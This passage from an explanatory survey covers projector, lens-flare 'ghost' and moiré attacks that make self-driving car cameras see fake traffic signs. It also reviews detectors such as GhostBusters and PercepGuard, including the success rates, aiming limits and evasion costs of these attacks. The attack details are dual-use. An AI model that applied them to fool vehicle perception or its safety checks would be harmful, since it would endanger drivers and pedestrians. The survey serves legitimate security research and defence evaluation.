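| 5 m | 2 | 5 | 10% | 14% | 0% |

Random guessing among eight signs would pick the attacker's choice 12.5% of the time, so the creation attack was hardly better than chance at four metres and no better at five. At one metre, the same pictures succeeded 98% of the time in software, so resolution was not the problem. The projector, lens and camera caused the difference by changing colours and brightness and adding noise.

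The effect of distance is less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers halved the number of pixels per side with each extra metre and said these values came from their formula. But with the constants they list, the formula gives a slower decline, to about 5 pixels per side at five metres instead of 2. If the formula is right, an attacker could have used finer pictures at the two longest distances and might have done better there.

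Attacks worked much better when the attacker knew the classifier. The system-aware attacker's creation attacks succeeded every time at one metre and only slightly less often from farther away, while the camera-aware attacker's succeeded 41% of the time at one metre. Alteration was somewhat harder, especially from three metres, because the real sign remained in the image underneath the ghost and the two did not line up perfectly. The best results thus depend on knowledge that carmakers keep secret. Man and colleagues suggest that patterns computed on one model may also work on another, but they did not test this. The poor results of published stickers on production cars are a reason for caution.

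### Other cameras and other pictures

The second camera had a smaller aperture and a simpler lens, which limited the ghost to 16 by 16 pixels at one metre. System-aware creation attacks succeeded 75% of the time at that distance, 46% at two metres, 34% at three and 12.5% at four. The researchers reused the colour and brightness measurements from the first camera and could not get automatic exposure to work on the second. The attack therefore doesn't require automatic exposure, but this test can't isolate the effect of exposure control because the lens, resolution and measurement accuracy also changed.

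The third was a Ring indoor security camera. The researchers displayed six photographs on a monitor and tried to make a classifier mislabel each one, counting any wrong label as a success. Patterns of 3 by 3 pixels succeeded every time. The classifier labelled one pair of sunglasses as a microwave or a screen, and a fur as a geyser. The attack was intended to stop the camera from recognising a burglar, but the classifier had no category for people, so the team used clothing and accessories instead.

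They also simulated the attack on two collections of everyday pictures, CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and ImageNet, which has 1,000. Attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded more often than those on road signs, even though its classifier included a published defence against adversarial examples. On ImageNet, the attacker could impose a particular label almost every time with patterns of at least 15 by 15 pixels, but success dropped sharply at 10 by 10. Causing any error at all was much easier. A single block of colour was enough for half the pictures, and 3 by 3 pixels were enough for all of them.

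A coarse pattern could be dangerous, because a car may fail to stop if its system misreads a stop sign as anything else. But to make a car brake where there is no sign, the attacker has to get the system to output one specific label.

### The outdoor test

The team then placed the first camera on the bonnet of a vehicle at a junction with a real stop sign. The projector stood on the kerb about four metres away. They tried system-aware alteration attacks at three times of day.

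At noon, with 40,000 lux of ambient light, every attack failed. At that level, the exposure formula predicts that an extra 400 lux would dim the scene by only 1%. The attacks succeeded 51% of the time at dusk (4,000 lux) and 42.9% of the time at night (30 lux, with the vehicle's headlights on). These rates were about 30% lower than at the same distance indoors, partly because the researchers had not repeated their colour and brightness measurements outside.

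The attack's success rate varied widely between signs. At dusk and at night, the attack changed the stop sign into a yield, added-lane or pedestrian-crossing sign in 100% of attempts. Success also varied in a simulation with 8 by 8 pixels, where the overall rate was 75% but the rate was close to 100% for most pairs of signs and zero for most of the rest. An attacker would choose a pair that works, so the average success rate of about half understates the risk for a stop sign.

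The dusk result also suggests that a ghost can work in brighter ambient light than a projection on an object. Lovisotto and colleagues put the limit for their projected patterns at about 400 lux, a tenth of the level in the dusk test. Their light scattered off a sign, so only a little of it reached the camera, whereas a ghost attack sends the beam straight into the lens. The two teams used different projectors, cameras and models, so the tenfold difference is only a rough guide.

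The researchers measured which label a classifier gave these images, and no car acted on them. For most tests, the researchers cropped the images to the relevant part themselves, which an object detector would have to do in a real system. The camera was on the bonnet, so there was also no windscreen to add reflections.

### Aiming at a moving car

Man and colleagues assume the attacker can track the victim's camera and keep the projector pointed at it. They cite earlier systems that located cameras and blinded them. Blinding a camera only requires enough light on the lens, but a ghost attack requires the right part of the projected picture to reach it.

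The attack requires precise aim. By the researchers' own figures, the light that forms the ghost comes from an area of 0.0156 square centimetres, about 1.25 millimetres across. If the camera moves by that much relative to the beam, the ghost shows a different part of the projected picture. On an ordinary road, a car's suspension moves the camera much farther than that.

The ghost also moves within the image as the car approaches the projector. Suppose a camera faces straight ahead, with the projector 4 metres in front and off to one side, and a real sign 20 metres in front. When the car advances one metre, the projector and its ghost each move a third farther from the centre of the image, on their own sides, while the sign moves only about 5% farther out. At 30 km/h, the car covers that metre in 0.12 seconds. An alteration attack requires the ghost to overlap the sign almost completely, so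 the attacker would have to correct the projector's position within a fraction of a second.

Distance also limits the time available. A car travelling at 50 km/h passes from five metres to one metre in front of a fixed projector in 0.29 seconds. In the 2020 timing experiment, a Tesla accepted a stop sign every time only when the image lasted longer than 416 milliseconds. To stay within the four-metre stretch for that long, the car would have to travel below about 35 km/h. A car waiting at a junction is a much easier target, and the outdoor test came closest to that situation.

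The researchers answer that the light needs to be on only briefly, because a few false frames can cause a wrong action, and they cite the Ben-Gurion group's phantom experiments as evidence. Those experiments show that a brief image can be enough, but they used consecutive frames of a steady sign. A projector that loses its aim would produce scattered frames with the picture shifted or cut off. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with printed patterns, since an attacker computes the pattern in advance and the camera's view keeps changing as the car moves. They do not rate an attack as reliably continuous if it works in fewer than 90% of frames.

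### Detecting a ghost

A lens hood would block some of the stray light, but it would also narrow the camera's view, which is a serious drawback on a car. Coatings reduce reflections without removing them, and Man and colleagues knew of no lens completely free of flare. They also doubted that standard defences against adversarial examples would help, because most assume that the attacker makes only small changes to an image, whereas a ghost can strongly change a large area.

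In 2020 the researchers were working on software to find ghosts in an image and check them for suspicious patterns. They expected three difficulties: ghosts are transparent and therefore hard to outline, natural ghosts are so common that false alarms are inevitable, and an attacker might design a ghost that also fools the detector.

*Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023), a journal extension by the same three researchers, extends the attack from classifiers, which the earlier work mainly studied, to object recognition systems, which must also find the object. This extra step did not stop the attack. Its success rate again depended on distance and reached 100% in the best cases.

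The new countermeasure checks whether a ghost overlaps any object the system has detected. It ignores ghosts elsewhere, since a ghost over empty road or sky does no harm. A natural ghost may still drift across a real sign, so the method also checks consistency over space and time to remove false alarms.

The researchers report a worst-case equal error rate of 5%, meaning that at the threshold where the two error rates match, the detector misses 5% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of real objects. It would miss 10 of 200 injected objects and wrongly flag 500 of 10,000 real ones. If a car ignored every flagged object, 500 would be far too many. Engineers could choose a more lenient threshold, which would miss more attacks, or have the car check flagged objects again in the next frames.

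Other work on flare could support such a check. In *Lens Flare-Aware Detector in Autonomous Driving*, Ma and Aelterman (2024) estimate the strength of flare around each detected object and adjust the detector's confidence accordingly. They designed the method for flare in general, so it offers no guarantee against someone who controls the light. Man also worked on a broader defence, *That Person Moves Like A Car*, which compares an object's movement with its label.

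### Moiré: a sign hidden in fine stripes

The second way to inject an image is through the sensor. A sensor measures light only at regularly spaced points, so it misrepresents any pattern too fine for that spacing. This error is called aliasing, and the coarse bands it produces are called moiré. They often appear in photographs of computer screens.

If stripes repeat every p pixels on the sensor, with p close to 1, the bands repeat every 1/|1/p − 1| pixels. Stripes that repeat every 0.98 pixels therefore produce bands that repeat every 49 pixels, even though nothing in the scene is 49 pixels wide. Each pixel samples the stripes at a slightly later point in their cycle than the pixel before it, and the sampling returns to its starting point after 49 pixels.

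Colour makes the effect stronger. Each pixel on a typical sensor sits behind a red, green or blue filter in a grid called the colour filter array. In the usual layout, columns of red and green filters alternate with columns of green and blue ones. If black and white stripes line up with these columns, the camera records orange when the white stripes fall on the red-and-green columns and blue when they fall on the green-and-blue ones. The camera's software then fills in the two colours that each pixel did not measure, a step called demosaicing, which spreads the false colour over the area.

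A person looking at the same surface sees neither colour. *Moiré Attack (MA)* (2021) explains that the optics of the eye blur the tiny coloured parts of a screen's pixels, and nerve cells combine what remains into a single colour. In 2024, researchers at the computer security conference ACSAC presented the moiré injection attack, which uses this difference between eye and camera to make a hidden traffic sign appear in the camera's image. Moving the stripes sideways by half a cycle changes the recorded colour, so if the stripes inside an octagon are offset from those outside it, the camera records an octagon while a person at a suitable distance sees an even grey surface.

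Evidence that moiré can mislead a model predates this attack. *Moiré Attack (MA)* simulated the bands that appear when someone photographs an LCD screen and used them to alter digital images. Some of the altered images made a neural network name the wrong object, and others failed. This supports the principle more than it supports an attack on the road, because causing some error in a stored image is easier than making a particular road sign appear on the sensor of a moving car.

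Distance severely limits the attack, because the spacing of the stripes must match that of the pixels. Suppose the stripes repeat every 0.98 pixels when the camera is 10 metres away. At 9.8 metres they repeat every pixel exactly, and the bands vanish. At 9 metres they repeat every 1.09 pixels, and the bands are only about 12 pixels wide, fine enough to break up a large sign. A car at 50 km/h covers the first 20 centimetres in about 14 milliseconds, less than one frame at 24 frames a second. Tilting or turning the camera also changes the match.

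Blur also hinders the attack. If the image moves by one full stripe cycle (about one pixel here) during the exposure, the stripes average out to grey before aliasing can occur. A slightly out-of-focus lens has the same effect, and some cameras have a filter that softens the image to prevent aliasing. The attack therefore works best on a still or nearly still camera at a known distance, and the attacker needs to know the camera's pixel spacing and field of view.

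The stripes may be visible to people. On a camera that spreads 1,280 pixels over a 50-degree view, each pixel covers about 7 millimetres at a distance of 10 metres. The black and white stripes would each be about 3.5 millimetres wide, which a person with good eyesight can just make out at that distance. That person might notice a finely striped panel but would have no reason to think of a traffic sign.

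### What bystanders can see

Unlike a split-second phantom, which escapes notice because it is brief, a ghost attack is hidden by the direction of its beam. The beam is narrow, and Man and colleagues argue that pedestrians outside it would not notice it. Someone who looked into the beam would see a bright light rather than a stop sign, because the sign forms only inside the lens. In principle, the attacker could keep the sign there as long as the beam stayed aimed at the camera. In a moiré attack, people can look directly at the source for any length of time without seeing the sign.

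Other researchers have used further differences between cameras and eyes. In *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) used flickering LEDs, whose light appears as stripes in cameras that record an image row by row. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) built a near-infrared display that some cameras record but people cannot see.

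Keeping the image hidden makes these attacks more complicated than projecting an ordinary phantom. A ghost attack reaches one camera at a time, from a few metres away, and works best if the attacker has studied both that type of camera and its software. A moiré pattern has to fit one kind of sensor at one distance.

Unlike a phantom on the road, a ghost in one car's lens would not show up on another car's dashboard camera, and a moiré sign probably would not appear in the same form on another sensor. An investigator would therefore need the images from the attacked camera itself. After a ghost attack, those images might show a bluish, half-transparent sign and, if the projector was in view, a burst of light on the opposite side of the frame.

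## GhostBusters: checking light, context, surface and depth

The Ben-Gurion researchers who fooled a Tesla with a projected pedestrian and an altered advertisement also built a defence called GhostBusters, which uses only the car's camera images to check whether each detected road sign is a phantom. They chose not to rely on radar or LiDAR because they had seen that the Tesla acted on its camera images even when nothing solid was there.

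Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Autonomous Cars from Phantom Attacks*, compared hundreds of phantoms with images of real objects and listed seven differences: size, viewing angle, focus, context, surface, light and depth. GhostBusters uses the last four. A size check would have caught the 16 cm phantom speed limit signs that fooled the Mobileye unit, but measuring size from images alone requires more than one camera facing the same way, according to the group's patent application, *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms*. In January 2020, IACR, an association of cryptology researchers, announced a paper describing the first version of the defence, which had no depth check (IACR, 2020).

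### One projected sign, four small pictures

Suppose someone projects a stop sign onto a leafy hedge beside the road. The object detector draws a box around the projection and labels it a stop sign. GhostBusters then makes four small pictures from that part of the frame and gives each one to a separate neural network.

The context network receives the sign's surroundings. GhostBusters cuts out a region with about a ninth of the full frame's area, shrinks it to 128 by 128 pixels and blanks the central 45 by 45 pixels to hide the sign. The network then estimates from the remaining pixels whether a road sign belongs there. In this example, the sign has leaves on every side and no visible post. That is only mildly suspicious, because real signs often stand in front of trees, and branches can hide the post.

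GhostBusters gives the surface network a tight, full-colour crop of the sign. A real stop sign has a smooth red and white surface. The projected one has leaf edges running through its letters and dark gaps where the light passed between the leaves, so this crop provides the clearest evidence that the sign is fake.

The light network receives the same tight crop, reduced to brightness alone. GhostBusters keeps only the largest of each pixel's red, green and blue values, so a red pixel with values of 200, 20 and 20 becomes 200, as does a white pixel with 200 in all three. Paint on a real sign reflects light differently from leaves lit by a projector, and the researchers write that a phantom gives off more light than a real sign usually does.

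The depth network uses a picture of the movement between two consecutive frames. A single camera cannot measure distance directly, but how a scene shifts as the car drives past is a good indication of what is near and what is far.

### Optical flow

Optical flow is the apparent movement of each point in a picture from one frame to the next. As a car drives forward, the points spread outwards from the centre of the picture, and nearby things move faster than distant ones. *ParaScale* (2026) gives a general formula for a moving camera. For a camera travelling straight ahead, it reduces to

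shift = x × m / Z

where x is the point's distance from the centre of the picture in pixels, m is how far the camera moves between frames and Z is the distance to the object, both in metres.

At 30 km/h and 24 frames a second, a car moves about 0.35 metres between frames. A real sign 10 metres ahead and 300 pixels from the centre of the image shifts by 300 × 0.35/10, or 10.5 pixels. Trees 30 metres ahead that appear right beside it shift by only 3.5 pixels. The 7-pixel difference at the edge of the sign shows that the sign stands well in front of the trees.

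The phantom on the hedge has no such jump. If the hedge is 10 metres away, the projected sign and the leaves around it shift by about 10.5 pixels. A leaf 20 cm deeper in the hedge shifts by about 10.3 pixels, and that difference is too small to show up reliably.

A flat surface moves uniformly in the sense that one rule describes the movement of every point on it. On a wall 10 metres away, a point 300 pixels from the centre shifts by 10.5 pixels and a point at 310 pixels shifts slightly more, with no sudden change between them. *CamFlow+* (2026) describes this rule as a single global transformation, called a homography, and contrasts it with a scene that has depth, where the movement varies from place to place. Turning the camera does not create false jumps, because the flow from rotation does not depend on distance, as *Dimensions of Motion* (2021) explains.

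GhostBusters calculates the flow with Gunnar Farnebäck's 2003 method, which fits a simple curve to the brightness around each pixel in both frames and works out how far the curve has moved. Along one row of pixels, the curve has the form ax² + bx + c. Moving it sideways leaves a unchanged and changes b, so the shift is (b₁ − b₂)/(2a), where b₁ and b₂ are the values in the first and second frames. If the brightness fits 2x² + 8x + 50 in one frame and 2x² − 4x + 44 in the next, the shift is 12/4, or 3 pixels.

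GhostBusters then turns the flow into a coloured picture, in which colour shows the direction of movement and brightness shows its speed, scaled so that the fastest point is brightest. A real sign in front of distant trees appears as a bright patch with a sharp edge, while the phantom on the hedge blends into the leaves around it.

By the same formula, the check is weak near the centre of the picture, where x is small and everything moves slowly. At 20 pixels from the centre, the sign in the example would shift by 0.7 pixels and the trees by about 0.2. When the car is stationary, there is no flow. In an evenly black area, such as the night sky, a is zero and there is nothing to follow. A phantom also has to appear in two consecutive frames before the software can match it from one to the next.

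The depth network's greatest difficulty is that real road signs are flat too. It can use the gap between a sign and its background, but a real sign bolted to a wall has almost no gap and moves just like a phantom on that wall. *Optical Flow in Mostly Rigid Scenes* (2017) isolates the gap more cleanly by first aligning two frames on a flat surface. Points on that surface then have no flow, and the remaining movement shows what is in front of or behind it. GhostBusters does not align frames this way, so its network must find the pattern in the raw flow.

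### Combining the four

Each of the four networks can classify the sign as real or phantom. GhostBusters takes the activations from an inner layer of each network, which are the numbers calculated just before its final answer, and joins them into one list. A fifth network, the combiner, uses this list to make the decision. The activations carry more detail than four yes-or-no votes, so the combiner can learn, for example, that a doubtful background matters more when the surface also looks wrong.

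Machine-learning researchers call this arrangement a committee of experts. The Ben-Gurion team preferred it to a single network because a single network would rely mostly on brightness, an obvious clue, and neglect the others. The four networks disagreed about 90% of the images. Each has only two possible answers, so at least one was wrong whenever they disagreed, and the system depends heavily on the combiner.

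The combiner can also output a probability instead of a verdict. In either case, it passes its result to the software that determines what the car does, and that software can still obey the sign.

### Night drives and nine surfaces

The researchers used a dashboard camera to film real signs while driving around city streets at night, and phantoms while driving past 40 different signs projected onto nine surfaces. An existing sign detector found the signs in both sets of video, and the team used 20,432 of the resulting images for training and 5,108 for testing.

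The context network needed different examples, so the researchers trained it on 20,658 street images with the centre blanked out. Some had contained a sign there and others had not. The network therefore learned where signs usually stand and did not depend on the places the team had chosen for its projections.

According to the patent application, the test images included phantoms on surfaces that were absent from training. This is a useful precaution, because a network might otherwise memorise nine walls and hedges. But a car films the same sign in many nearly identical frames, and the researchers do not report whether they kept all the frames of each real sign together in either the training set or the test set. If they did not, the test was easier than judging signs in an unfamiliar city.

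### What GhostBusters caught

GhostBusters caught 99.4% of the phantoms in the test with its threshold set so that it rejected no real signs. Nassi and colleagues published this result in 2020 and repeated it in 2023. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6%, so it missed four times as many phantoms. The patent application gives a lower figure for the single network, 90.6%, and doesn't explain the difference.

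The patent application also includes an ablation study, in which the researchers removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed. All the figures are true positive rates at zero false positives. The light network's figure appears as "0.0.17", which is probably a misprint for 0.017.

| Networks in use | True positive rate |
|---|---|
| Context | 0.049 |
| Surface | 0.796 |
| Light | 0.017 |
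| Depth | 0.150 |
| Context and surface | 0.986 |
| Context and light | 0.221 |
| Context and depth | 0.725 |
| Surface and light | 0 |
| Surface and depth | 0.990 |
| Light and depth | 0.985 |
| Context, surface and light | 0.667 |
| Context, surface and depth | 0.987 |
| Context, light and depth | 0.987 |
| Surface, light and depth | 0.993 |
| All four | 0.994 |

The depth network contributes most to the full committee. Removing it lowers the rate from 0.994 to 0.667, while removing any other network lowers it by less than 0.01. But the depth network alone catches only 15% of phantoms, probably because some real signs also move with their background. The light network is almost useless by itself, but light and depth together catch 98.5%.

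Some results look odd, such as the surface network catching 79.6% of phantoms alone but none when combined with the light network. The requirement of zero false positives can cause this, because a single unusual real sign can force the threshold too high. For example, if a detector scores images from 0 to 1 for how much they resemble a phantom, and one real sign scores 0.99 while the rest score below 0.3, the threshold has to be above 0.99. The detector then misses every phantom with a lower score.

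The team also reports the area under the curve (AUC), which is less sensitive to single images. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen phantom scores higher than a randomly chosen real sign. GhostBusters' AUC was above 0.99, so the four networks together separate the two groups well. The ablation supports combining clues, but not the researchers' stronger view that each of the four adds something important. Removing context changes the rate by only 0.001, or five images at most.

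Nassi and colleagues also tested GhostBusters behind seven published sign detectors. Without it, the detectors accepted between 81.2% and 99.7% of the phantoms. They give two figures for the share of phantoms still accepted with GhostBusters, 0.01% in one place and less than 1% on average in another. The second figure fits the rest of their results. If GhostBusters misses 0.6% of the phantoms that reach it, the overall rate should be about 0.5% to 0.6%. A rate of 0.01% would be less than one image in the test set of 5,108.

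These rates are for single images, but an attack usually lasts for several frames. If GhostBusters has an independent 0.6% chance of missing each frame of a ten-frame phantom, the chance that at least one frame gets through is 1 − 0.994¹⁰, or about 6%. A car that acts on a single accepted frame would be fooled at that rate, while one that needs several would be much safer. However, misses are unlikely to be independent, because a phantom that looks convincing in one frame probably looks convincing in the next.

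GhostBusters is small, with about one million parameters, and took 1.2 of the 42 milliseconds between frames to check each sign on a desktop graphics card. The team processed the signs in batches of 500, which uses a graphics card efficiently. A car checks one or two signs at a time on a different kind of chip, so each sign could take longer, but the time between frames allows for a much slower check.

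### Attacks on the detector itself

An attacker who knows about GhostBusters could try to fool it along with the object detector. The researchers tested this with eight published white-box methods for computing misleading patterns. Under these attacks, the committee's accuracy was on average more than 50% higher than any single network's.

The researchers believe an attacker has to satisfy four conflicting demands. A smooth surface hides the projection's texture, but road signs rarely belong on smooth walls. A brighter projection is easier for the camera to detect, but its light looks less natural. The attacker controls the projected pixels but not the surface they fall on, and the depth network responds to how that surface moves.

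This argument is persuasive for a still picture. But a projector can also show a moving one, and an attacker could in principle slide the projected sign across the wall to imitate the jump in movement at a real sign's edge. This would be difficult because the right amount of sliding depends on the passing car's speed and position, and a second car's camera would record the wrong movement. The researchers do not report testing this attack.

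The GhostBusters paper compares each network's accuracy alone with its accuracy inside the committee, which shows that the other networks can compensate for one that has failed. This comparison is weaker evidence about an attacker who computes one pattern against all four networks and the combiner together. The paper also does not describe projecting the computed patterns onto a real surface, whose texture would distort them and probably make the attacks less effective.

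Another team (Kim, Shin and Jo, 2022) later extended the design in *Adversarial Example Detection Based on Improved GhostBusters* by adding a feature for image frequency, which measures how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next. They report that their version detects phantoms better than the original and also helps against adversarial examples.

### What zero false positives means

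A test with no errors does not prove that the error rate is zero. If a detector wrongly rejects a share p of all real signs, the chance that it makes no errors on n independent signs is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The test set contained 5,108 images. Even if all of them had shown real signs, the test could not rule out a false positive rate of about 0.06% (3/5,108).

At that rate, a car that passes 1,000 signs a day would reject about three real signs every five days, or more than 200 a year. The true limit is higher because many of the 5,108 images showed phantoms. If half of them did, the limit doubles to 0.12%, or more than one real sign a day.

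The false positive rate in the test was zero because the researchers set the threshold just high enough that no real sign in the test set exceeded it. A new real sign has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being more suspicious than all n signs in the test. With 5,108 real signs, the expected false positive rate on new roads is therefore about 0.02%, or one rejected sign every five days for the same car.

Both calculations assume that the images are independent, but frames of the same sign are not. If the test contained 2,554 images of real signs and each sign appeared in 20 of them, the team tested only about 128 different signs. The limit would then be 2.3%, or 23 signs a day. The researchers do not say how many different signs they used, so the real uncertainty lies between these figures.

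### The cost of rejecting a real sign

Rejecting a real stop sign can be worse than obeying a false one, and the driver has little warning because nothing unusual happens until the car fails to slow down. According to the patent application, accepting every real object is generally safer, even if more phantoms get through, and even a small false positive rate could make the defence impractical.

How small the rate must be depends on how common phantoms are. Let q be the share of detected signs that are phantoms, O the harm of obeying a phantom and R the harm of rejecting a real sign. Rejecting whatever GhostBusters flags does more good than harm if

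q × TPR × O > (1 − q) × FPR × R

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With a TPR of 0.994, an FPR of 0.02% and equal harms, q has to exceed about 0.02%. That is one phantom in 5,000 signs, or one every five days for a car that passes 1,000 signs a day. If rejecting a real sign is ten times as harmful, the car would have to meet two phantoms a day.

Most drivers probably meet fewer than one phantom a year. Even at one a year, and with equal harms, the FPR would have to be below about 0.0003%. Demonstrating that reliability would require testing the detector on more than a million independent real signs without an error. An attacker who picks a dangerous moment raises O, which makes the filter more worthwhile, but ordinary drivers still bear the harm of every false rejection.

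Engineers could let GhostBusters readily reject a sign that raises the speed limit to 90, because a wrong rejection only makes the car drive too slowly for a while. They could require much stronger evidence before it rejects a stop sign. This would leave the car more exposed to false stop signs than to false speed limits, which is safer than the reverse on most roads.

The car can also respond in ways other than obeying or rejecting the sign. Guo and colleagues mention fail-safe responses to a sign-recognition system that seems to have malfunctioned, such as returning control to the driver or making an emergency stop. An emergency stop would be a poor response to a suspected phantom stop sign, because the attacker wants the car to stop. Warning the driver and braking gently would give the driver time to decide and would do little harm if the sign turned out to be real.

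### Pedestrians, daylight and screens

The team tested GhostBusters on projected road signs at night. The patent application also covers traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians, but those would need their own training images, because training on road signs doesn't teach a network where pedestrians, for example, usually appear.

Depth might help more with a pedestrian than with a sign. Suppose a flat figure on the asphalt has its feet 10 metres ahead of the car and its head 15 metres ahead. When the car moves forward 0.35 metres, the flow formula predicts that points at the feet will move outwards by 3.5% of their distance from the centre of the picture, and points at the head by 2.3%. All parts of a real person standing 10 metres away would move by 3.5%. The difference is small in a single pair of frames, and the researchers did not measure whether their network could detect it.

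Daylight mainly affects the light network, which was trained on signs lit by headlights and street lamps. In the sun, real signs are much brighter and shadows fall across them. If the network fails in daylight, GhostBusters might reject real signs or accept phantoms shown on screens. The failure would matter little for projected phantoms, because projections seldom work in bright light.

A stop sign on a digital billboard leaves the surface check almost nothing to detect, because a screen is flat and smooth and shows no leaves or bricks. The light check might still catch it, since a screen produces its own light and may look too bright at night. But the screen's owner or a hacker can dim it, and the network was trained only on light from a projector. A printed billboard, like the one that repeatedly stopped Andy Weedman's Tesla, would be even harder for the light check to catch, because it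 reflects light much as a real sign does.

The context network could still catch the phantom, since a stop sign surrounded by a hamburger advertisement has no post and is in an unlikely place. But it was trained on street scenes with the signs blanked out, so it would need examples of billboards to do this reliably.

Depth could help too, because a stop sign in the middle of a billboard moves with the rest of the screen. The evidence is mixed for a sign in the corner, where the team put its stop sign in the 2020 demonstration. Two sides of that sign lie near the edge of the screen, with the distant road beyond them, so the movement changes abruptly there, much as it does around a real sign. A video advertisement also adds movement unrelated to distance.

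In the ablation study, the context and depth networks together caught 72.5% of the projected signs, compared with 99.4% for all four networks. The rate for screens could be higher or lower, but 72.5% is a rough estimate of the protection left when an attacker can avoid the light and surface checks.

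## Later detectors: other displays and consistency over time

GhostBusters was trained on projections at night, so it may be weaker against a billboard screen. Two more phantom detectors appeared in 2024: *PhaDe*, in an IEEE journal on information security, and *DeGhost*, at the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy. Two other defences, PercepGuard and VOGUES, look for inconsistencies in the detected object instead of traces of a display. PercepGuard checks whether the object moves as its label implies, and VOGUES checks whether it has the parts it should have.

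### Displays that were not in the training images

A network trained only on phantoms from one projector may learn to detect them by that projector's quirks, such as a colour cast. An attacker could then evade it by using a different projector model.

One possible remedy is to train the network on several displays with a loss that aligns features across them. A loss is a number that training tries to make as small as possible, and features are the numbers inside the network that describe an image. In its simplest form, a loss of this kind is

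L = C + λD

where C measures classification errors, D measures how much the average features of phantoms differ between devices, and λ sets the balance. Suppose a feature averages 0.9 for projected phantoms and 0.3 for phantoms on monitors. Even if the network classifies all of them correctly, the gap of 0.6 adds to the loss, so training pushes the network towards features that all displays share. An unfamiliar display is more likely to have those features too.

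A detector can have a high average detection rate on unfamiliar displays and still perform poorly on one of them. If a test used ten unfamiliar devices equally and a detector caught 95% of the phantoms overall, it might have caught every phantom from nine devices but only half of those from the tenth. An attacker who could try several displays against a copy of the detector would choose the tenth.

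### Comparing an object's movement with its label

PercepGuard never examines the picture, so it avoids the problem of unfamiliar displays. Man, Muller and colleagues, who describe it in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, designed it mainly against alteration attacks, such as a pattern on the back of a car that makes the car behind detect a person.

PercepGuard takes an object's label from the object detector and a series of boxes from the tracker. It describes each box by the coordinates of its centre, its height and its width. A recurrent neural network reads the boxes in order, updates a running summary after each one, and uses that summary to calculate which type of object the boxes most likely belong to. If that type differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

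An object labeled "person" that stays in the middle of the picture while the car drives at 40 mph is probably a misclassified vehicle, because a real pedestrian ahead would quickly grow larger and drift to one side.

Man and colleagues tested the system on cars, buses, trucks, bikes and pedestrians in BDD100K, a collection of American driving videos. It caught more than 99% of attacks that were not designed to evade it, but raised false alarms for 5% of real objects, or about 50 a day for a car that tracked 1,000 objects daily. They therefore recommend passing a warning to the planning software instead of telling the car to ignore the object.

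PercepGuard needs about five frames to reach its full accuracy, which the researchers calculate as 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But the test videos ran at only five frames a second, so five frames covered 0.8 seconds from first to last. At 30 frames a second, an object moves only a sixth as far between frames, so five frames may not be enough.

### Real pictures on a moving truck

The team also tested PercepGuard on ordinary pictures of people and stop signs, which are phantoms in the strict sense. They showed the pictures on the back of a truck, either on a 40-inch monitor fixed to it or with a projector on the dashboard of the car behind. The car's camera recorded the drive, and the team later analysed the video with the detector YOLOv3 and a version of PercepGuard that also used the car's speed.

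| Picture | Display | Attacks YOLOv3 accepted | Accepted attacks PercepGuard caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Monitor | 63.2% | 83.3% |
| People | Projector | 58.8% | 100% |
| Stop signs | Monitor | 40.0% | 100% |
| Stop signs | Projector | 20.0% | 100% |

PercepGuard missed two attacks, both of which used pictures of people on the monitor. The two vehicles were moving at only 2 mph, a plausible speed for a pedestrian. The 83.3% in the table is consistent with 10 detections in 12 attacks, so the rates come from small samples.

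YOLOv3 may have accepted fewer stop signs because the pictures showed no pole, and the researchers suggest that the detector also uses an object's surroundings. An attacker could easily add a pole to the picture.

In the same study, PercepGuard outperformed NIC, an earlier defence that looks for unusual activity inside an image-recognition network. NIC could not detect the real-picture attacks, because an ordinary picture of a person produces normal activity in the network. This is direct evidence that a defence against computed patterns can fail against phantoms.

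However, the truck made PercepGuard's task easier, because a stop sign that travels down the road ahead of the car is obviously wrong. The phantoms in the Ben-Gurion experiments appeared on the road, a wall or a stationary screen.

### Attackers who know about PercepGuard

An attacker who knows how PercepGuard works can try to change the boxes as well as the label. The researchers computed patterns that made the detector label a car as a person and draw a more upright box around it. On the BDD100K videos, PercepGuard caught 98.74% of these attacks when the pattern covered 20 by 20 pixels of a 416 by 416 image, but 85.67% when it covered 60 by 60. A 60 by 60 pattern could cover the rear of most cars in the videos.

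Adding speed data made evasion harder. Two cars travelling together at 30 mph can produce the same boxes as a stationary car facing a person who is standing still, but the speed sensor distinguishes them. In a simulator, a version that used the car's own speed and the object's relative speed caught 99.35% of attacks that targeted only the camera. The rate fell to 85.26% when the attacker also falsified the car's own speed, and to 72.74% when the attacker falsified the relative speed from LiDAR as well.

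Man and colleagues summarise their results as a 5% false positive rate and a 99% true positive rate against attackers who know the defence, but these figures come from different tests. They measured the 5% rate on the real videos, where PercepGuard had no speed data and caught 86% of the attacks with the largest patterns. The 99% rate comes from the simulator, where the false positive rate was about 8%.

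The team also simulated a projector powerful enough to change anything in view except the sky. Without speed data, PercepGuard caught only 42.35% of these attacks on the real videos, because the attacker could move the bounding boxes. With speed data, it caught 96.91% in the simulator. The researchers estimate that a projector bright enough to evade PercepGuard would cost about $13,000 at night and $375,000 by day. An attacker avoids that expense if the phantom already moves like the object it is labeled as.

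### Two phantoms that move correctly

Suppose an attacker projects a video of a walking pedestrian onto a roadside wall for several seconds. PercepGuard has plenty of frames to examine, but the figure crosses the wall at walking pace and grows as the car approaches, as a real person there would, so the boxes match the label. PercepGuard might catch a figure that slid along the wall at 30 km/h, but a life-size recording of a real person walking already moves at the right speed.

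A figure lying flat on the road is easier to detect. If the picture covers 5 metres of road, as in the earlier example, the figure becomes 3.3 times as tall in the camera image as the car moves from 20 metres away to 10, while a real person would become only twice as tall. At 30 km/h, the approach takes 1.2 seconds, which is long enough to measure the difference.

PercepGuard may still miss a flat figure of a person, even one that grows too quickly. Its network was trained to tell people from cars and bikes, not real people from flat figures, so the figure may resemble a person more than any other class. Training the network with examples of flat figures could help, but Man and colleagues did not test this.

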